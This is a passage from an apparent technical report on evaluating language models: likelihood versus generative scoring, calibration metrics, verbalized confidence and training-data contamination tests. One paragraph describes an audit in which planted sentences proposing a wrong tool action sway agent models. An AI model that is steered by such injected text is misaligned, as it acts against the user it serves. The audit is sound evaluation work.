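LLaMA 65B beats Falcon 40B in the first two columns and loses to it in the third. Across all eight models, generating a letter and comparing the likelihoods of the letters give results within 2.4 points of each other. Scoring the full answers changes the results by up to 15 points, raising some and lowering others. So for these models, the choice between the two kinds of likelihood scoring mattered more than the choice between likelihood scoring and generation. The prompts included five solved examples, which helped the models reply with only a letter.

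Chat models behave differently when the prompt contains no such examples. In *My Answer is C*, Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024) tested six open chat models on MMLU and on 414 opinion-survey questions. They asked each question ten times with the options in different orders, recorded the most likely letter at the first token, and used a trained classifier to identify the choice in the written reply. For the smallest Llama 2 chat model, the two answers differed in up to 66% of cases on the survey questions, largely because the model declined to answer in its written reply. On MMLU they differed in 51% of cases, and the model's accuracy was 41.0% when scored by its text and 34.9% when scored by its first token.

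The two methods can give similar accuracy but disagree on individual questions. Mixtral 8x7B scored 66.3% and 65.9%, yet the answers differed on 9% of questions. The prompt could also distort the first-token score more than the written answers. When it contained a sample reply ending in "Answer: C", the first token of the largest Llama 2 model favoured C about 85% of the time, while its written answers were more evenly spread.

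*The CompMath-MCQ Dataset* argues for likelihood scoring partly because the order of the options can distort generated answers. But Wang and colleagues found that written answers were more consistent across orderings than first-token scoring in five of the six models. The two claims concern different forms of likelihood scoring, but the measured result deserves more weight than the general argument.

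The gap persists in current models. Berriche, Shalby and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent*, audited eight cybersecurity benchmarks. For eight open-weight models they compared likelihood scoring with generative scoring, and they left out GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 because the APIs did not return the necessary probabilities. On a benchmark of 30,000 questions called RedSage-Bench, the median gap was only 2.8 points, but two models moved much further. The same benchmark comes with three rules for extracting a letter from a written reply, and Berriche and colleagues applied all three to the same stored replies:

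| Model | Likelihood | Reply is only the letter | Reply starts with the letter | Letter found by pattern search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4 | 86.6% | 2.1% | 45.6% | 45.7% |
| Qwen3.6 | 59.2% | 86.6% | 86.6% | 85.9% |
| Llama-3.3 | 84.8% | 61.3% | 85.8% | 85.1% |
| Primus-Merged | 73.8% | 0.3% | 80.0% | 79.0% |

Primus-Merged usually put the correct letter first and then kept writing, so the strictest rule gave it almost no credit. A low generative score can therefore reflect poor answer extraction more than poor knowledge. It can also result from a bad prompt or a limit that cuts the reply short. On the 100 computer-security questions in MMLU, standardizing the whole procedure raised Gemma-4's generative score from 59% to 90%. The score of GPT-OSS, an open-weight reasoning model from OpenAI, rose from 36% to 86%. With so few questions, the figures are uncertain by up to 7.5 points either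 way, but the gains were much larger. For these two models, the standardized generative test showed more ability than likelihood scoring, which had given 66% for Gemma-4 and 49% for GPT-OSS on the same questions.

Bondielli, Passaro and colleagues (2026) provide the broadest comparison in *Likelihood Ranking doesn't Scale Like Prompting in LLMs*. In a control experiment on 51 open models, they scored each option by its likelihood as a continuation of a prompt containing the question and all the options. Accuracy rose with model size at about the same rate as when the models wrote their answers. But the correlation between the two accuracies was 0.54, so a model's score by one method is a poor guide to its score by the other.

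Bondielli and colleagues' main experiment removed the question format. They turned 88,910 questions from ten datasets into plain statements, one for each option, and checked whether the model gave the true statement the highest probability per token. Across 95 open models, accuracy on this test rose only slowly with size, and training to follow instructions made little difference. Prompted accuracy was lower than this in small models but far higher in large ones. They conclude that much of the improvement on multiple-choice tests comes from models getting better at selecting answers, and less from a sharper preference for true statements. This is plausible, but a statement's likelihood also depends on its wording, so a model may have learned a fact and still assign a low probability to a particular phrasing of it.

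### Minimal pairs and surprisal

Likelihood scoring also works for tests that don't ask the model a question. A minimal pair consists of two texts that differ in one feature, such as "The label on the bottles is torn" and "The label on the bottles are torn". If a model gives the first a log-likelihood of −31.2 and the second −34.9, the grammatical sentence is about 40 times as probable. The words before the verb are identical, so their probabilities cancel, and the difference comes from the verb and the words after it. Researchers often report surprisal, the negative log-probability. *Extending Minimal Pairs with Ordinal Surprisal Curves and Entropy Across Applied Domains* (Katz, 2026) describes BLiMP, a benchmark of 67,000 such pairs covering many points of English grammar.

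Comparing the probabilities a model assigns to the two sentences in a minimal pair tests whether its predictions follow the grammatical rule. Asking a chat model which sentence is grammatical tests its ability to judge sentences instead. In 2023, Hu and Levy advised researchers not to replace probability measurements with prompts. Wang and colleagues would limit that advice to tasks that are easy to express as probabilities, and minimal pairs are the clearest example of such a task.

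These tests can also detect an influence too weak to change the model's output. Liao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Provenance Sensitivity in LLM Agent Action Selection*, studied models that choose software tools on a user's behalf. They added a sentence proposing a wrong action and marked it as coming from a trusted or an untrusted source. On open-weight models, the sentence lowered the log-odds of the correct action by an average of 2.08 when marked trusted and 1.10 when marked untrusted. Changing the mark altered the action the model produced in only 5.4% of cases, so an evaluator who saw only the output would need many more trials to find the effect. For GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, Liao and colleagues used a forced-choice question instead, which separated strong from weak influence on GPT-4o mini but not on GPT-4o.

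Scoring answers by likelihood can work better than asking the model a question, even when both are possible. *Do LLMs Know a Good Hypothesis When They See One?* (2026) tested whether models could tell a scientific paper's real hypothesis from invented alternatives. Across seven open models, the real hypothesis received the higher likelihood score in 69% to 74% of comparisons, and logit-based scoring did better than asking a model to judge. Some of this accuracy may come from memorization, if the papers were in the training data.

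All these comparisons are limited by how the answers are worded. A model may divide its probability among several wordings of the same answer, such as "bath" and "bathtub", so each wording looks less likely than the answer itself. Wiegreffe, Finlayson and colleagues call this surface form competition in *Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy*. As the title indicates, moving more probability onto the listed options does not always make the model's choices more accurate.

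Katz extends surprisal to rating scales with a method that needs less access. The prompt ends just before a rating from 1 to 5, and the evaluator reads the probability of each digit and takes the most likely one as the rating. The entropy, −Σ p log p, measures the uncertainty in that rating. Probabilities of 0.02, 0.03, 0.05, 0.80 and 0.10 for the digits 1 to 5 give a rating of 4 with an entropy of 0.74. Probabilities of 0.05, 0.15, 0.25, 0.35 and 0.20 also give a 4, but with an entropy of 1.47. Five digits fit easily in a list of the 20 most likely tokens, so an evaluator can run this test on a chat model that still returns such a list.

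### Why reasoning models fit the method badly

Even with full access, likelihood scoring would not work well on a reasoning model. The probability that such a model reaches a given answer is the average of the answer's probability after each trace it could write, weighted by how likely the trace is. *Variational Reasoning for Language Models* (2025) distinguishes this average from the answer's probability when the model skips the trace. Scoring the options directly after the question measures the probability without a trace, but customers of a reasoning model may never use it that way.

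The evaluator can instead let the model write one trace and score the options after it. *LUMOS* (2026) does this for questions that involve reasoning, joining question, trace and answer into one sequence. The result depends on the trace. Take a model that writes one of three traces for a question whose correct answer is B:

| Trace | Probability of the trace | Probability of B after it | Log-probability of B |
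|---|---|---|---|
| Reaches B | 0.6 | 0.99 | −0.01 |
| Reaches C | 0.3 | 0.01 | −4.61 |
| Reaches no conclusion | 0.1 | 0.40 | −0.92 |

The model's overall probability of answering B is 0.594 + 0.003 + 0.040, or 0.637, but no single trace gives a figure near that. To estimate it, the evaluator has to average the probabilities over many traces. Averaging the log-probabilities instead gives −1.48, which corresponds to a probability of only 0.23, because one confident wrong trace greatly lowers the average.

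Log-probabilities add very little once the model has finished reasoning. The answer is usually nearly certain by then, so counting how often the model writes B gives almost the same estimate and needs only the text. Log-probabilities are more useful partway through a trace. *Answer-Distribution Trajectories* (2026) defines the probability of each answer after every step of the reasoning, which shows when a model settles on its choice. Measuring these probabilities requires the full trace and the ability to resume the model from any point in it, which in practice means using an open-weight model.

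### Which comparisons survive

The objection from reasoning models is convincing for ordinary exam questions. On MMLU or ARC, an evaluator limited to generative scoring can't measure the margin between the options but can still measure accuracy, which for current models is often a better measure of what the model can do. Closed and open models remain comparable if evaluators use the same prompts, length limits and extraction rules for both. Generative scoring also works for base models if the prompt includes a few solved examples.

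Without token probabilities, evaluators can run HellaSwag, PIQA and WinoGrande only as different tests, in which the model picks a lettered answer. Scores from these lettered versions can rank current models against each other, but they aren't comparable with scores from the originals.

On closed models that offer only chat, evaluators can't test minimal pairs, rank plain statements, or measure perplexity, a standard measure of how well a model predicts a fixed body of text. All three require the probability of a text the evaluator chose, and letting the model reason before answering doesn't provide it. Evaluators also can't extend the historical record to these models, because OpenAI's published GPT-3 results on most of these tasks came from per-token likelihoods, which no outsider can compute for GPT-6 Astra.

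## Measuring calibration

An accuracy score tells an evaluator how often a model is right, but not which of its answers to trust. For that, the model's confidence has to mean something. A model is calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that of all the answers it gives with 70% confidence, 70% are correct. In symbols:

P(correct | confidence = p) = p, for every p from 0 to 1

Evaluators can estimate a model's confidence from its token probabilities, from how often it gives the same answer when they repeat a question, or from the number it states when asked how confident it is. The strongest closed models don't return token probabilities, so evaluators have to use one of the other two methods.

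### From a diagram to a single number

Evaluators usually start with a reliability diagram. They sort the answers by confidence into groups, called bins, and plot each bin's accuracy against its average confidence. The points lie on the diagonal if the model is calibrated and below it if the model is overconfident. *Capabilities of GPT-4 on Medical Challenge Problems* (2023) presents one for practice questions from the US medical licensing exam, with the probability of the chosen option as the confidence. In the bin where GPT-4's average probability was 0.96, 93% of its answers were right. At a similar probability, only 55% of GPT-3.5's answers were right.

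The expected calibration error (ECE) reduces the diagram to one number. It is the average gap between accuracy and confidence, weighted by the number of answers in each bin. For N answers in bins B_1 to B_M:

ECE = Σ_m (|B_m| / N) × |acc(B_m) − conf(B_m)|

Take 100 answers, 60 with a confidence of 0.9 and 40 with a confidence of 0.6:

| Confidence | Answers | Correct | Accuracy | Gap | Share of answers | Gap × share |
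|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 60 | 45 | 0.75 | 0.15 | 0.6 | 0.09 |
| 0.6 | 40 | 24 | 0.60 | 0 | 0.4 | 0 |

The ECE is 0.09, or 9%. A common variant, the root-mean-square (RMS) calibration error, squares the gaps before averaging them, then takes the square root, which gives large gaps more weight. Here it is √(0.6 × 0.15²), or about 0.116.

The Brier score needs no bins. It is the average of (c − y)², where c is the confidence in an answer and y is 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it is wrong. A correct answer at 0.9 adds 0.01 to the total, and a wrong one adds 0.81. The 100 answers have a Brier score of 0.222. *AugMix* (2019) explains that the Brier score is the squared RMS error (0.0135 here) plus a term that depends only on how mixed the right and wrong answers are within each bin (0.2085 here).

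A low calibration error does not make confidence useful. In the example, 69 of the 100 answers are correct. A model that gave the same answers with a confidence of 0.69 every time would have an ECE of zero and a slightly better Brier score, 0.214, but its confidence would not help anyone decide which answers to check. *CALIBER* (2026) therefore also reports the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. The AUROC is 0.58 for the original example and 0.5, the level of chance, for the constant 0.69. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) describes a more extreme case, in which a model that is always wrong and always gives a confidence of 0% has no calibration error.

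*Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models* (2026) points out that calibration also depends on which questions are asked. Suppose a model reports 0.7 confidence in each of its answers to 50 medical questions and 50 history questions, and gets 25 of the medical questions and 45 of the history questions right. It is right 70% of the time overall, so its ECE is zero, but a doctor who relied on its medical answers would be wrong half the time.

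### What token probabilities showed

The best-known early results came from inside the companies. In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) tested four Anthropic models, the largest with 52 billion weights. They showed each model a question with lettered options and took the probability it gave each letter as its confidence in that option. The biggest models were well calibrated on the multiple-choice tasks in BIG-Bench, a large, varied set of tests. Calibration generally improved with model size and with solved examples in the prompt.

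The result depended on the question format. The model had to see the options before answering, because otherwise it would split its probability among different wordings of the same answer. When Kadavath and colleagues replaced the last option with "none of the above", accuracy and calibration dropped, and even the largest model chose that option too rarely.

They extended the method to open questions by having the model write an answer, showing it that answer, and asking whether the answer was true or false. They used the probability of "true" as the model's confidence. Without examples in the prompt, this figure stayed close to 50% and was poorly calibrated, but it was much better calibrated with 20 examples.

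Almost all of these tests used base models. Kadavath and colleagues also tested a model trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people rate a model's replies and training makes highly rated replies more likely. This model looked badly miscalibrated, but raising the temperature to 2.5 largely fixed the problem on three tests. For a question with two options, that adjustment turns probabilities of 0.98 and 0.02 into 0.83 and 0.17, which lowers the confidence without changing the ranking of the options.

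OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) similarly found that RLHF left GPT-4 less well calibrated than its base model. *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models* argues that this result did much to establish calibration as the standard test of a model's confidence.

Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) offer an explanation in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*. A base model's training penalises it by the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the text that came next. Suppose option A is right 60% of the time on a certain kind of question. A model that gives A a probability of 0.7 has an average penalty of 0.696, and one that gives it 0.6 has 0.673, the lowest possible. Training therefore pushes the probability toward the true frequency, provided the model can learn to make the correction. If training instead gives one point per right answer, choosing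 A 60% of the time earns 0.52 points on average and always choosing A earns 0.6, so training pushes the probability of A toward 1.

Nakkiran and colleagues checked this on three versions of a small model, Mistral 7B. The base version and a version trained with the same kind of penalty to imitate written replies were better calibrated than a version also trained on preferences between pairs of replies.

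### Repeating the test on current models

Outsiders could run part of this test on GPT-4o, which returned log-probabilities. *Your Pre-trained LLM is Secretly an Unsupervised Confidence Calibrator* (2025) measured GPT-4o's expected calibration error at 21.2% and reduced it to 7.0% using Gemma-3-12B, a small open-weight base model.

An evaluator can probably still draw a reliability diagram from the probabilities of the option letters for GPT-6 Luna and GPT-6.1 Terra, but only with reasoning off. Evaluators cannot do this for GPT-6 Astra, any Claude model or Gemini 3.x.

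The GPT-4 report compares the calibration of the base model with that of the post-trained model. Outsiders can't repeat this comparison on the models in OpenAI's GPT-6 guide, because none of them is a base model. If they find a current closed model overconfident, they therefore can't tell whether post-training made it so. Anyone can run the full comparison on open-weight families that include a base version.

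### Asking the same question many times

If an API returns only text, the evaluator can estimate an answer's probability by asking the question n times and counting how often the answer appears. The standard error of the estimate, for an answer with probability p, is

√(p(1 − p) / n)

Estimating a probability of 0.9 by sampling gives a standard error of 0.1 with nine replies, 0.03 with 100, and 0.01 with 900. For a model that answers directly, a single call that returns log-probabilities gives the probability with no sampling error. A reasoning model also generates a reasoning trace for each reply. If each reply used 1,186 output tokens, as the example response in OpenAI's guide does, 900 replies to one question would use more than a million tokens.

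Researchers draw far fewer answers. For this kind of estimate, Kadavath and colleagues drew 30 per question, and Nakkiran and colleagues drew 50. At p = 0.9, the standard errors are 0.055 and 0.042, respectively.

The noise moves questions into the wrong bins, so it does not average out over a large benchmark. A perfectly calibrated model might give its top answer a probability of 0.9 on every question and be right on 90% of them. If the evaluator asks each question ten times, about 35% of the questions will produce the same answer all ten times. The model will seem certain of those answers but will be right on only 90% of them. On other questions the answer will appear eight times or fewer, and the model will seem underconfident. With a separate bin for each count, the expected ECE is about 7%, although the true value is zero. With 50 replies per question it is still about 3%. Published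 calibration errors from repeated sampling therefore tend to be too high, and evaluators should compare them only when the number of samples per question was the same.

For a reasoning model, counting how often an answer appears across repeated samples estimates its probability over all the traces the model could write. A single log-probability cannot do this, and the advantage partly makes up for the cost of repeated sampling.

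The provider also controls how the samples are drawn. On Claude Opus 4.7 and most later Claude models, Anthropic rejects non-default values of temperature, top_p and top_k. From the API version dated 21 October 2026, it rejects any request that includes these settings, on every model. OpenAI fixes temperature and top_p whenever a model reasons.

Anthropic sets top_p to 0.99 by default on the restricted models and does not accept a value of 1. At each step, the software keeps the most likely tokens until their probabilities add up to at least 0.99, and discards the rest. If four possible tokens have probabilities of 0.90, 0.06, 0.035 and 0.005, the first three add up to 0.995, so the fourth never appears. Without the cut, it would appear about 50 times in 10,000 replies.

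Removing unlikely tokens before sampling hardly changes the estimate for a likely answer that directly follows the question, but the effect compounds over a long reasoning trace. If the cuts remove 0.1% of the probability at an average step, the 1,000-token traces that can still occur had only about 37% of the total probability before the cuts. Answer frequencies in repeated samples are still accurate for the service that customers use, but they are a less reliable guide to the model's full distribution, especially for rare answers. The temperature correction that worked for Kadavath and colleagues is also harder to apply, because rescaling the observed frequencies leaves an answer that never appeared in the sample at zero.

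### Grouping answers by meaning

Counting works easily for letters and numbers. For open questions, the evaluator first has to decide which replies are the same answer. Ten replies to "Who wrote *Middlemarch*?" might be:

| Reply | Times | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| "George Eliot" | 4 | George Eliot |
| "It was George Eliot" | 2 | George Eliot |
| "Mary Ann Evans" | 1 | George Eliot |
| "Jane Austen" | 2 | Jane Austen |
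| "Charlotte Brontë" | 1 | Charlotte Brontë |

Counted as text, the most common reply has a share of 40%. Counted by meaning, George Eliot has 70%. Semantic entropy, which Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar introduced in 2023, measures how widely the replies are spread over the different meanings:

−Σ_c p(c) log p(c)

The entropy over meanings is −Σ p(c) ln p(c), where p(c) is the share of replies with meaning c. For shares of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 it is 0.80, while the same formula applied to the shares of the five wordings gives 1.47. The difference of 0.67 comes entirely from phrasing. Grouping replies by meaning requires knowing, for example, that Mary Ann Evans was George Eliot's real name. Evaluators usually leave this grouping to another language model, whose mistakes then become part of the measurement.

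Nakkiran and colleagues used this approach for more than 650 evaluations of Qwen, Gemini, Mistral and Llama models on two sets of maths problems and two of factual questions. They measured a model's confidence as the share of its answers that had the most common meaning, then checked whether that meaning was correct. Base models that answered directly were nearly always well calibrated, whether they replied in a word or a sentence, and small models did about as well as large ones. Many of the models trained to follow instructions were overconfident.

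Reasoning made base models appear underconfident. On grade-school maths problems, the most common answer was almost always right, even when only a modest share of replies gave it. If 30 of 50 replies give the right answer, the method records 60% confidence in it, which counts as underconfidence. But that figure is accurate for a customer who asks once, because they have a 60% chance of getting the right answer. Before calling a reasoning model underconfident, an evaluator has to say whether the confidence refers to a single reply or to the most common answer among many.

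### Asking the model for a number

Verbalized confidence is much cheaper. The evaluator asks for an answer and a confidence from 0 to 100 in the same request, which works on any API. Early results were discouraging. Hsiao recounts that in 2024 Xiong and colleagues found that models were systematically overconfident, and that Dai and Wang later found that the models' confidence figures clustered on a few round numbers. If a model writes only 85, 90 or 95, evaluators can't use its confidence to separate good answers from bad ones very finely.

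Researchers who used models to grade text had noticed the same clustering in the ratings and used log-probabilities to get around it. One method, G-Eval, multiplies each possible rating by its probability and adds up the results. The previous section gave two distributions over the ratings 1 to 5, both with 4 as the most likely rating. G-Eval would score them 3.93 and 3.50.

Even so, well-known benchmarks now base their calibration figures on verbalized confidence. *Humanity's Last Exam* (2025), a set of very hard questions on many subjects, asks the model for an answer and a confidence from 0% to 100%, and reports the RMS calibration error. *AssertBench* (2025) describes the calculation, which sorts the answers by confidence, divides them into bins of equal size, compares average confidence with accuracy in each bin, and combines the gaps. *TCSAlgBench* (2026), a test of proofs in theoretical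 computer science, follows *Humanity's Last Exam* and uses bins of 40 for its 398 problems. In this test, the model states its confidence while writing a proof, by estimating how likely a separate checker is to accept it.

These choices affect the result. *AssertBench* uses bins of 50 and *AugMix* uses bins of 100. *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models* also refers to *Humanity's Last Exam* for the metric, but describes 20 bins of equal width, such as 90% to 95%. Small bins add noise that looks like miscalibration. With 40 answers per bin, a perfectly calibrated model would show an RMS error of about 5% if its confidence were always 0.9, and about 8% if it were always 0.5.

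A more serious problem is that calibration error on a very hard test mostly reflects accuracy. When *Humanity's Last Exam* came out, all the models its developers tested had low accuracy and high calibration error, which *Why Language Models Hallucinate* put above 70% for most models. A model that writes "90%" after every answer has an error of 80 points if it gets 10% right, and 40 points if it gets half right. A later model can therefore halve its calibration error by solving more questions, without its stated confidence becoming any more informative.

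Recent studies of other tasks differ on how reliable high stated confidence is. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) found that current models routinely state confidence of 90 to 100 but are right far less often. Almost all of GPT-5.6 Sol's ratings were in that range, while Claude Fable 5's were more spread out. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) found no model well calibrated overall, but some models' highest ratings were reliable. For those ratings, the gap between stated confidence and accuracy was 0.008 for GPT-5.2, 0.05 for Claude Opus 4.5 and 0.12 for Gemini 3.1.

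*ConfidenceBench* (2026) scored 15 models on 200 private questions using the Brier score. The most accurate model was not the best calibrated, newer models were not always better than older ones, and two models beat the human tester. Stated confidence can also partly predict which open problems a model will settle. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* (2026), Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues had GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra choose open conjectures in geometry that it gave itself at least a 50% chance of settling, and then try 87 of them. The AUROC was 0.714, meaning that in a random pair of one settled and one unsettled conjecture, the model had given the settled one the higher chance about 71% of the time.

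### How much the prompt matters

Hsiao's September 2026 study of models as judges of text makes the strongest case for verbalized confidence. Its three datasets contain claims to check against a source document (AggreFact), news summaries rated by experts (SummEval), and replies to users' requests rated by several people (HelpSteer2).

The baseline prompt asks for a true-or-false verdict and a confidence from 0 to 100, with a description of what each range means. Hsiao added two things. One is a warning that the model has been consistently overconfident in the past and should look for reasons it might be wrong. The other is a short debate, in which the model argues for "true", then for "false", and then decides. These are the calibration errors for eight of the ten models on 2,700 AggreFact examples, computed as an ECE with equal numbers of answers per bin:

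| Model | Baseline prompt | With the warning | With the warning and the debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 8.0% | 4.8% | 4.1% |
| GPT-4.1 | 11.2% | 4.0% | 4.4% |
| GPT-5.2 | 9.7% | 5.8% | 7.6% |
| GPT-5.4 | 12.7% | 7.1% | 9.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 9.1% | 4.2% | 3.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10.2% | 7.5% | 8.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 17.7% | 12.9% | 13.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 13.1% | 11.9% | 11.2% |

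Sonnet 4.5's error fell from 9.1% to 3.3%, though a chart in the same paper gives 8.9% and 3.8%. The warning accounts for most of the improvement. On GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, adding the debate reversed part of it. The debate helped some models use more of the scale from 0 to 100, but its effect on verdicts differed between older and newer models. With both the warning and the debate, the older models lost 1.8 points of accuracy on average and the newer ones gained 0.7.

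Hsiao then compared verbalized confidence with G-Eval on SummEval and found that the better method depended on the model generation. With GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, agreement with the experts' ratings declined less on the more subjective criteria when the scores came from G-Eval. With GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, it declined less when they came from verbalized confidence. Hsiao concludes that the advice to prefer log-probabilities no longer applies to recent models.

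Only four models allowed the comparison, two on each side of the change, which is little evidence for that conclusion. GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 had to run with reasoning off, so the comparison can't show how the two methods would rank when those models reason. It also didn't measure calibration. Hsiao used a rank correlation, which depends only on how similarly two lists order the summaries. Halving every confidence figure would leave the rank correlation unchanged but could make the calibration much worse. In the table above, which reports calibration, the newer GPT models do worse than GPT-4o with all three prompts.

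### Whether a stated number can replace a probability

Other research still favours token probabilities, at least on older models. In *Fact-Checking with Large Language Models via Probabilistic Certainty and Consistency*, Wang, Khalid and colleagues (2026) had models judge whether claims were true and computed a confidence score from two parts. The first is generally the gap between the probabilities of "true" and "false", so probabilities of 0.80 and 0.15 give a gap of 0.65. For the second, the model explains the claim once assuming it is true and once assuming it is false, and another model checks whether the explanations contradict each other.

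On a set of scientific claims, the combined score reduced Gemini 2.5 Pro's ECE from 23.5% with verbalized confidence to 12.9%. On claims that require several facts, GPT-4o mini's fell from 39.4% to 20.8%. Neither part of the score did as well alone, so token probabilities account for only part of the improvement. These closed models also belong to the generation in which Hsiao found log-probabilities to be the better choice, so the two studies don't contradict each other. The same comparison would matter most for Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6 Astra, but nobody outside the companies can run it on those models.

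Researchers only partly understand how the confidence number a model writes relates to its internal state. Hsiao cites work by Kumaran and colleagues on open-weight models, which suggests that verbalized confidence carries information that the token probabilities lack. *Auditing the Judge* (Gulati and Wunder, 2026) shows that a model's output can also omit information present in its internal activations. Gulati and Wunder had three open models judge their own solutions to maths problems, then compared two ways of finding errors: the model's probability of "yes" and a small classifier trained on its activations. When a reviewer could check only 5% of the solutions, the classifier found more of the errors in all six tests, by a median of 7.4 percentage points. The classifier worked less well on a problem set it wasn't trained on, and it requires open weights.

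Developers can also train a model's stated confidence directly. *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly* (2026) rewarded a model for justified confidence and penalised confident mistakes. Afterwards, most of the model's errors came with low stated confidence, and its reasoning was as accurate as before. The paper concludes that the confidence signal was already present in the pre-trained model, and that training changed how the model translated it into a number. This is good for users, but an evaluator may find a much lower calibration error in a new release even if only the way it reports confidence has changed.

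Verbalized confidence therefore does not fully replace log-probabilities. It may be good enough for practical jobs such as deciding which answers a person should check, and on most leading models it is the only inexpensive option. But it measures what the model writes about its confidence, which changes with the prompt. With Hsiao's baseline prompt, Claude Sonnet 4.6 is better calibrated than GPT-4.1, with a calibration error of 10.2% against 11.2%. With the warning and the debate, GPT-4.1 is much better calibrated, at 4.4% against 8.1%, though neither model changed between the tests. Token probabilities also depend on the prompt, as the trouble with "none of the above" showed, but the model uses them to produce its answer, whereas a stated confidence is additional text.

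Evaluators who have only text can recover some of the missing information by comparing a model's stated confidence with how often it repeats the same answer. If a model writes "95%" but gives the same answer in only 30 of 50 replies, its stated confidence does not match its behaviour. The standard error on that 60% is about 7 points, so a gap of 35 points is far too large to be chance. The check works on any closed model and needs no answer key, but it requires 50 replies per question.

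## Detecting test questions in the training data

A benchmark score means less if the model has already seen the questions. Benchmarks are public, and developers train models on large parts of the internet, so test questions can end up in the training data, sometimes with their answers. Evaluators call this contamination. Many tests for it use the probabilities a model assigns to the benchmark's wording, but the leading closed models do not return those probabilities. Evaluators lose less without these tests than the number of published methods suggests, because many of the methods barely beat chance under fair conditions.

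### Why familiar text is less surprising

In training, a model predicts each token of a text from the tokens before it, and the software adjusts the weights to make the actual next token slightly more probable. Much of the improvement in prediction carries over to other texts, because the model is learning grammar and facts. Some of it can be specific to the text's exact wording, especially if the text appears many times in the training data. Contamination tests look for this text-specific improvement. They are a form of membership inference, the general task of deciding whether a given text was in a model's training data.

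The usual measure of surprise is perplexity, the exponential of the average negative log-probability. For a text of N tokens:

perplexity = exp(−(log p(x_1) + … + log p(x_N | x_1, …, x_(N−1))) / N)

A perplexity of 1 means the model gave every token in the text a probability of 1. A perplexity of 10 means its predictions were, on average, as uncertain as a choice among ten equally likely tokens. The simplest contamination test treats any text with a perplexity below a set threshold as seen in training.

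This test can't distinguish text the model has seen from text that is easy to predict. A list of the numbers from 1 to 100 has a low perplexity whether or not the model has seen the list. *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?* (Duan, Suri et al., 2024) describes two common corrections. Both start from the loss, which is the average negative log-probability. One subtracts a second model's loss on the same text, so text that is easy for both models to predict no longer stands out. The other divides the loss by the text's length after compression with zlib, a program that shrinks repetitive text the most. The second model, called the reference model, should be trained on similar data that excludes the text, but such data is hard to find because developers collect many of the same web pages.

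### The least likely tokens

Shi, Ajith and colleagues (2023), in *Detecting Pretraining Data from Large Language Models*, start from the idea that an unseen text usually contains a few words the model finds very unlikely, and a seen text contains fewer. Their test, Min-K%, averages the log-probabilities of only the least likely k% of tokens. Here are two texts of four tokens, with k set to 25:

| | Log-probabilities | Average | Perplexity | Min-K% score |
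|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text A | −0.1, −0.2, −3.0, −0.3 | −0.9 | 2.46 | −3.0 |
| Text B | −0.9, −0.9, −0.9, −0.9 | −0.9 | 2.46 | −0.9 |

Perplexity does not distinguish the two texts. Min-K% gives text B the higher score, so B looks more like text the model has seen. Shi and colleagues used the least likely 20% of tokens in their experiments.

A later version, Min-K%++, also considers what else the model expected at each position. A log-probability of −2.4 is ordinary before a surname, where every token is unlikely, but striking where the model strongly expected something else. *From Unfamiliar to Familiar* (2026) gives the score of a token as

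(log p(x_t | x_1, …, x_(t−1)) − μ) / σ

where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the log-probability over the whole vocabulary at that position, weighted by each token's probability. In the three-word example from the start ("noon", "six" and "dawn"), μ is −0.83 and σ is 0.65, so "noon" scores 0.65 and "dawn" −2.42. The test then averages the lowest k% of these scores.

### The published order of the questions

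None of these scores has a known false alarm rate, but the test introduced in *Proving Test Set Contamination in Black Box Language Models* (Oren, Meister and colleagues, 2023) does. In most benchmarks the order of the questions is arbitrary, so a model that has never seen the benchmark should not systematically assign the published order a higher probability than a random one. Training on the published file may raise that order's probability.

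The evaluator joins the questions into one long text in their published order and computes its log-likelihood, then does the same for m random orders. If b of the random orders are likelier than the published one, the p-value is

p = (b + 1) / (m + 1)

If two of 99 random orders are more likely under the model than the published order, p is 0.03, meaning that an uncontaminated model would give a result this extreme about 3% of the time. With m random orders, p cannot fall below 1/(m + 1), so Oren and colleagues also offer a version that splits the benchmark into groups of neighbouring questions. This version compares the published order in each group with the average of its shuffled orders, and combines the differences in a standard statistical test.

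They checked this version on a model with 1.4 billion weights, trained on 20 billion tokens with ten test sets mixed in. The test missed the sets that appeared once, with p-values from 0.16 to 0.48, but detected those that appeared ten times or more, with p-values of 2 × 10^−11 or lower. It became reliable at about four copies.

Oren and colleagues found little sign of contamination when they tested five open models on eight benchmarks. The lowest p-value was 0.001, for Mistral 7B on the easier ARC questions, which they considered borderline given how many tests they ran. *MEGAVERSE* (2023) applied the method to multilingual benchmarks and found p-values below 0.001 for instruction-following versions of Gemma, Llama 2 and Mistral. The guarantee holds only if the published order is arbitrary. Oren and colleagues suspected that at least 14 of MMLU's 57 files failed this condition, for example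 because they contained duplicates or numbered items.

### Why a top-k list is not enough

All of these tests need prompt log-probabilities, because they score text that the evaluator supplies. Top-k lists for generated tokens can't replace them, even if the evaluator steps through the benchmark one token at a time, because Min-K% depends on improbable tokens, which those lists leave out. Min-K%++ needs the mean and standard deviation of log-probabilities over the whole vocabulary, and the order test needs the log-likelihood of long runs of questions.

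In 2023, Shi and colleagues could still run one such test, Min-K%, on a closed model. They tested a version of GPT-3 with extracts from 100 copyrighted books, and for nearly 90 of the books Min-K% marked more than half the extracts as seen in training. Since OpenAI ended the echo option, nobody outside the company can repeat this on its current models.

### How well the tests worked

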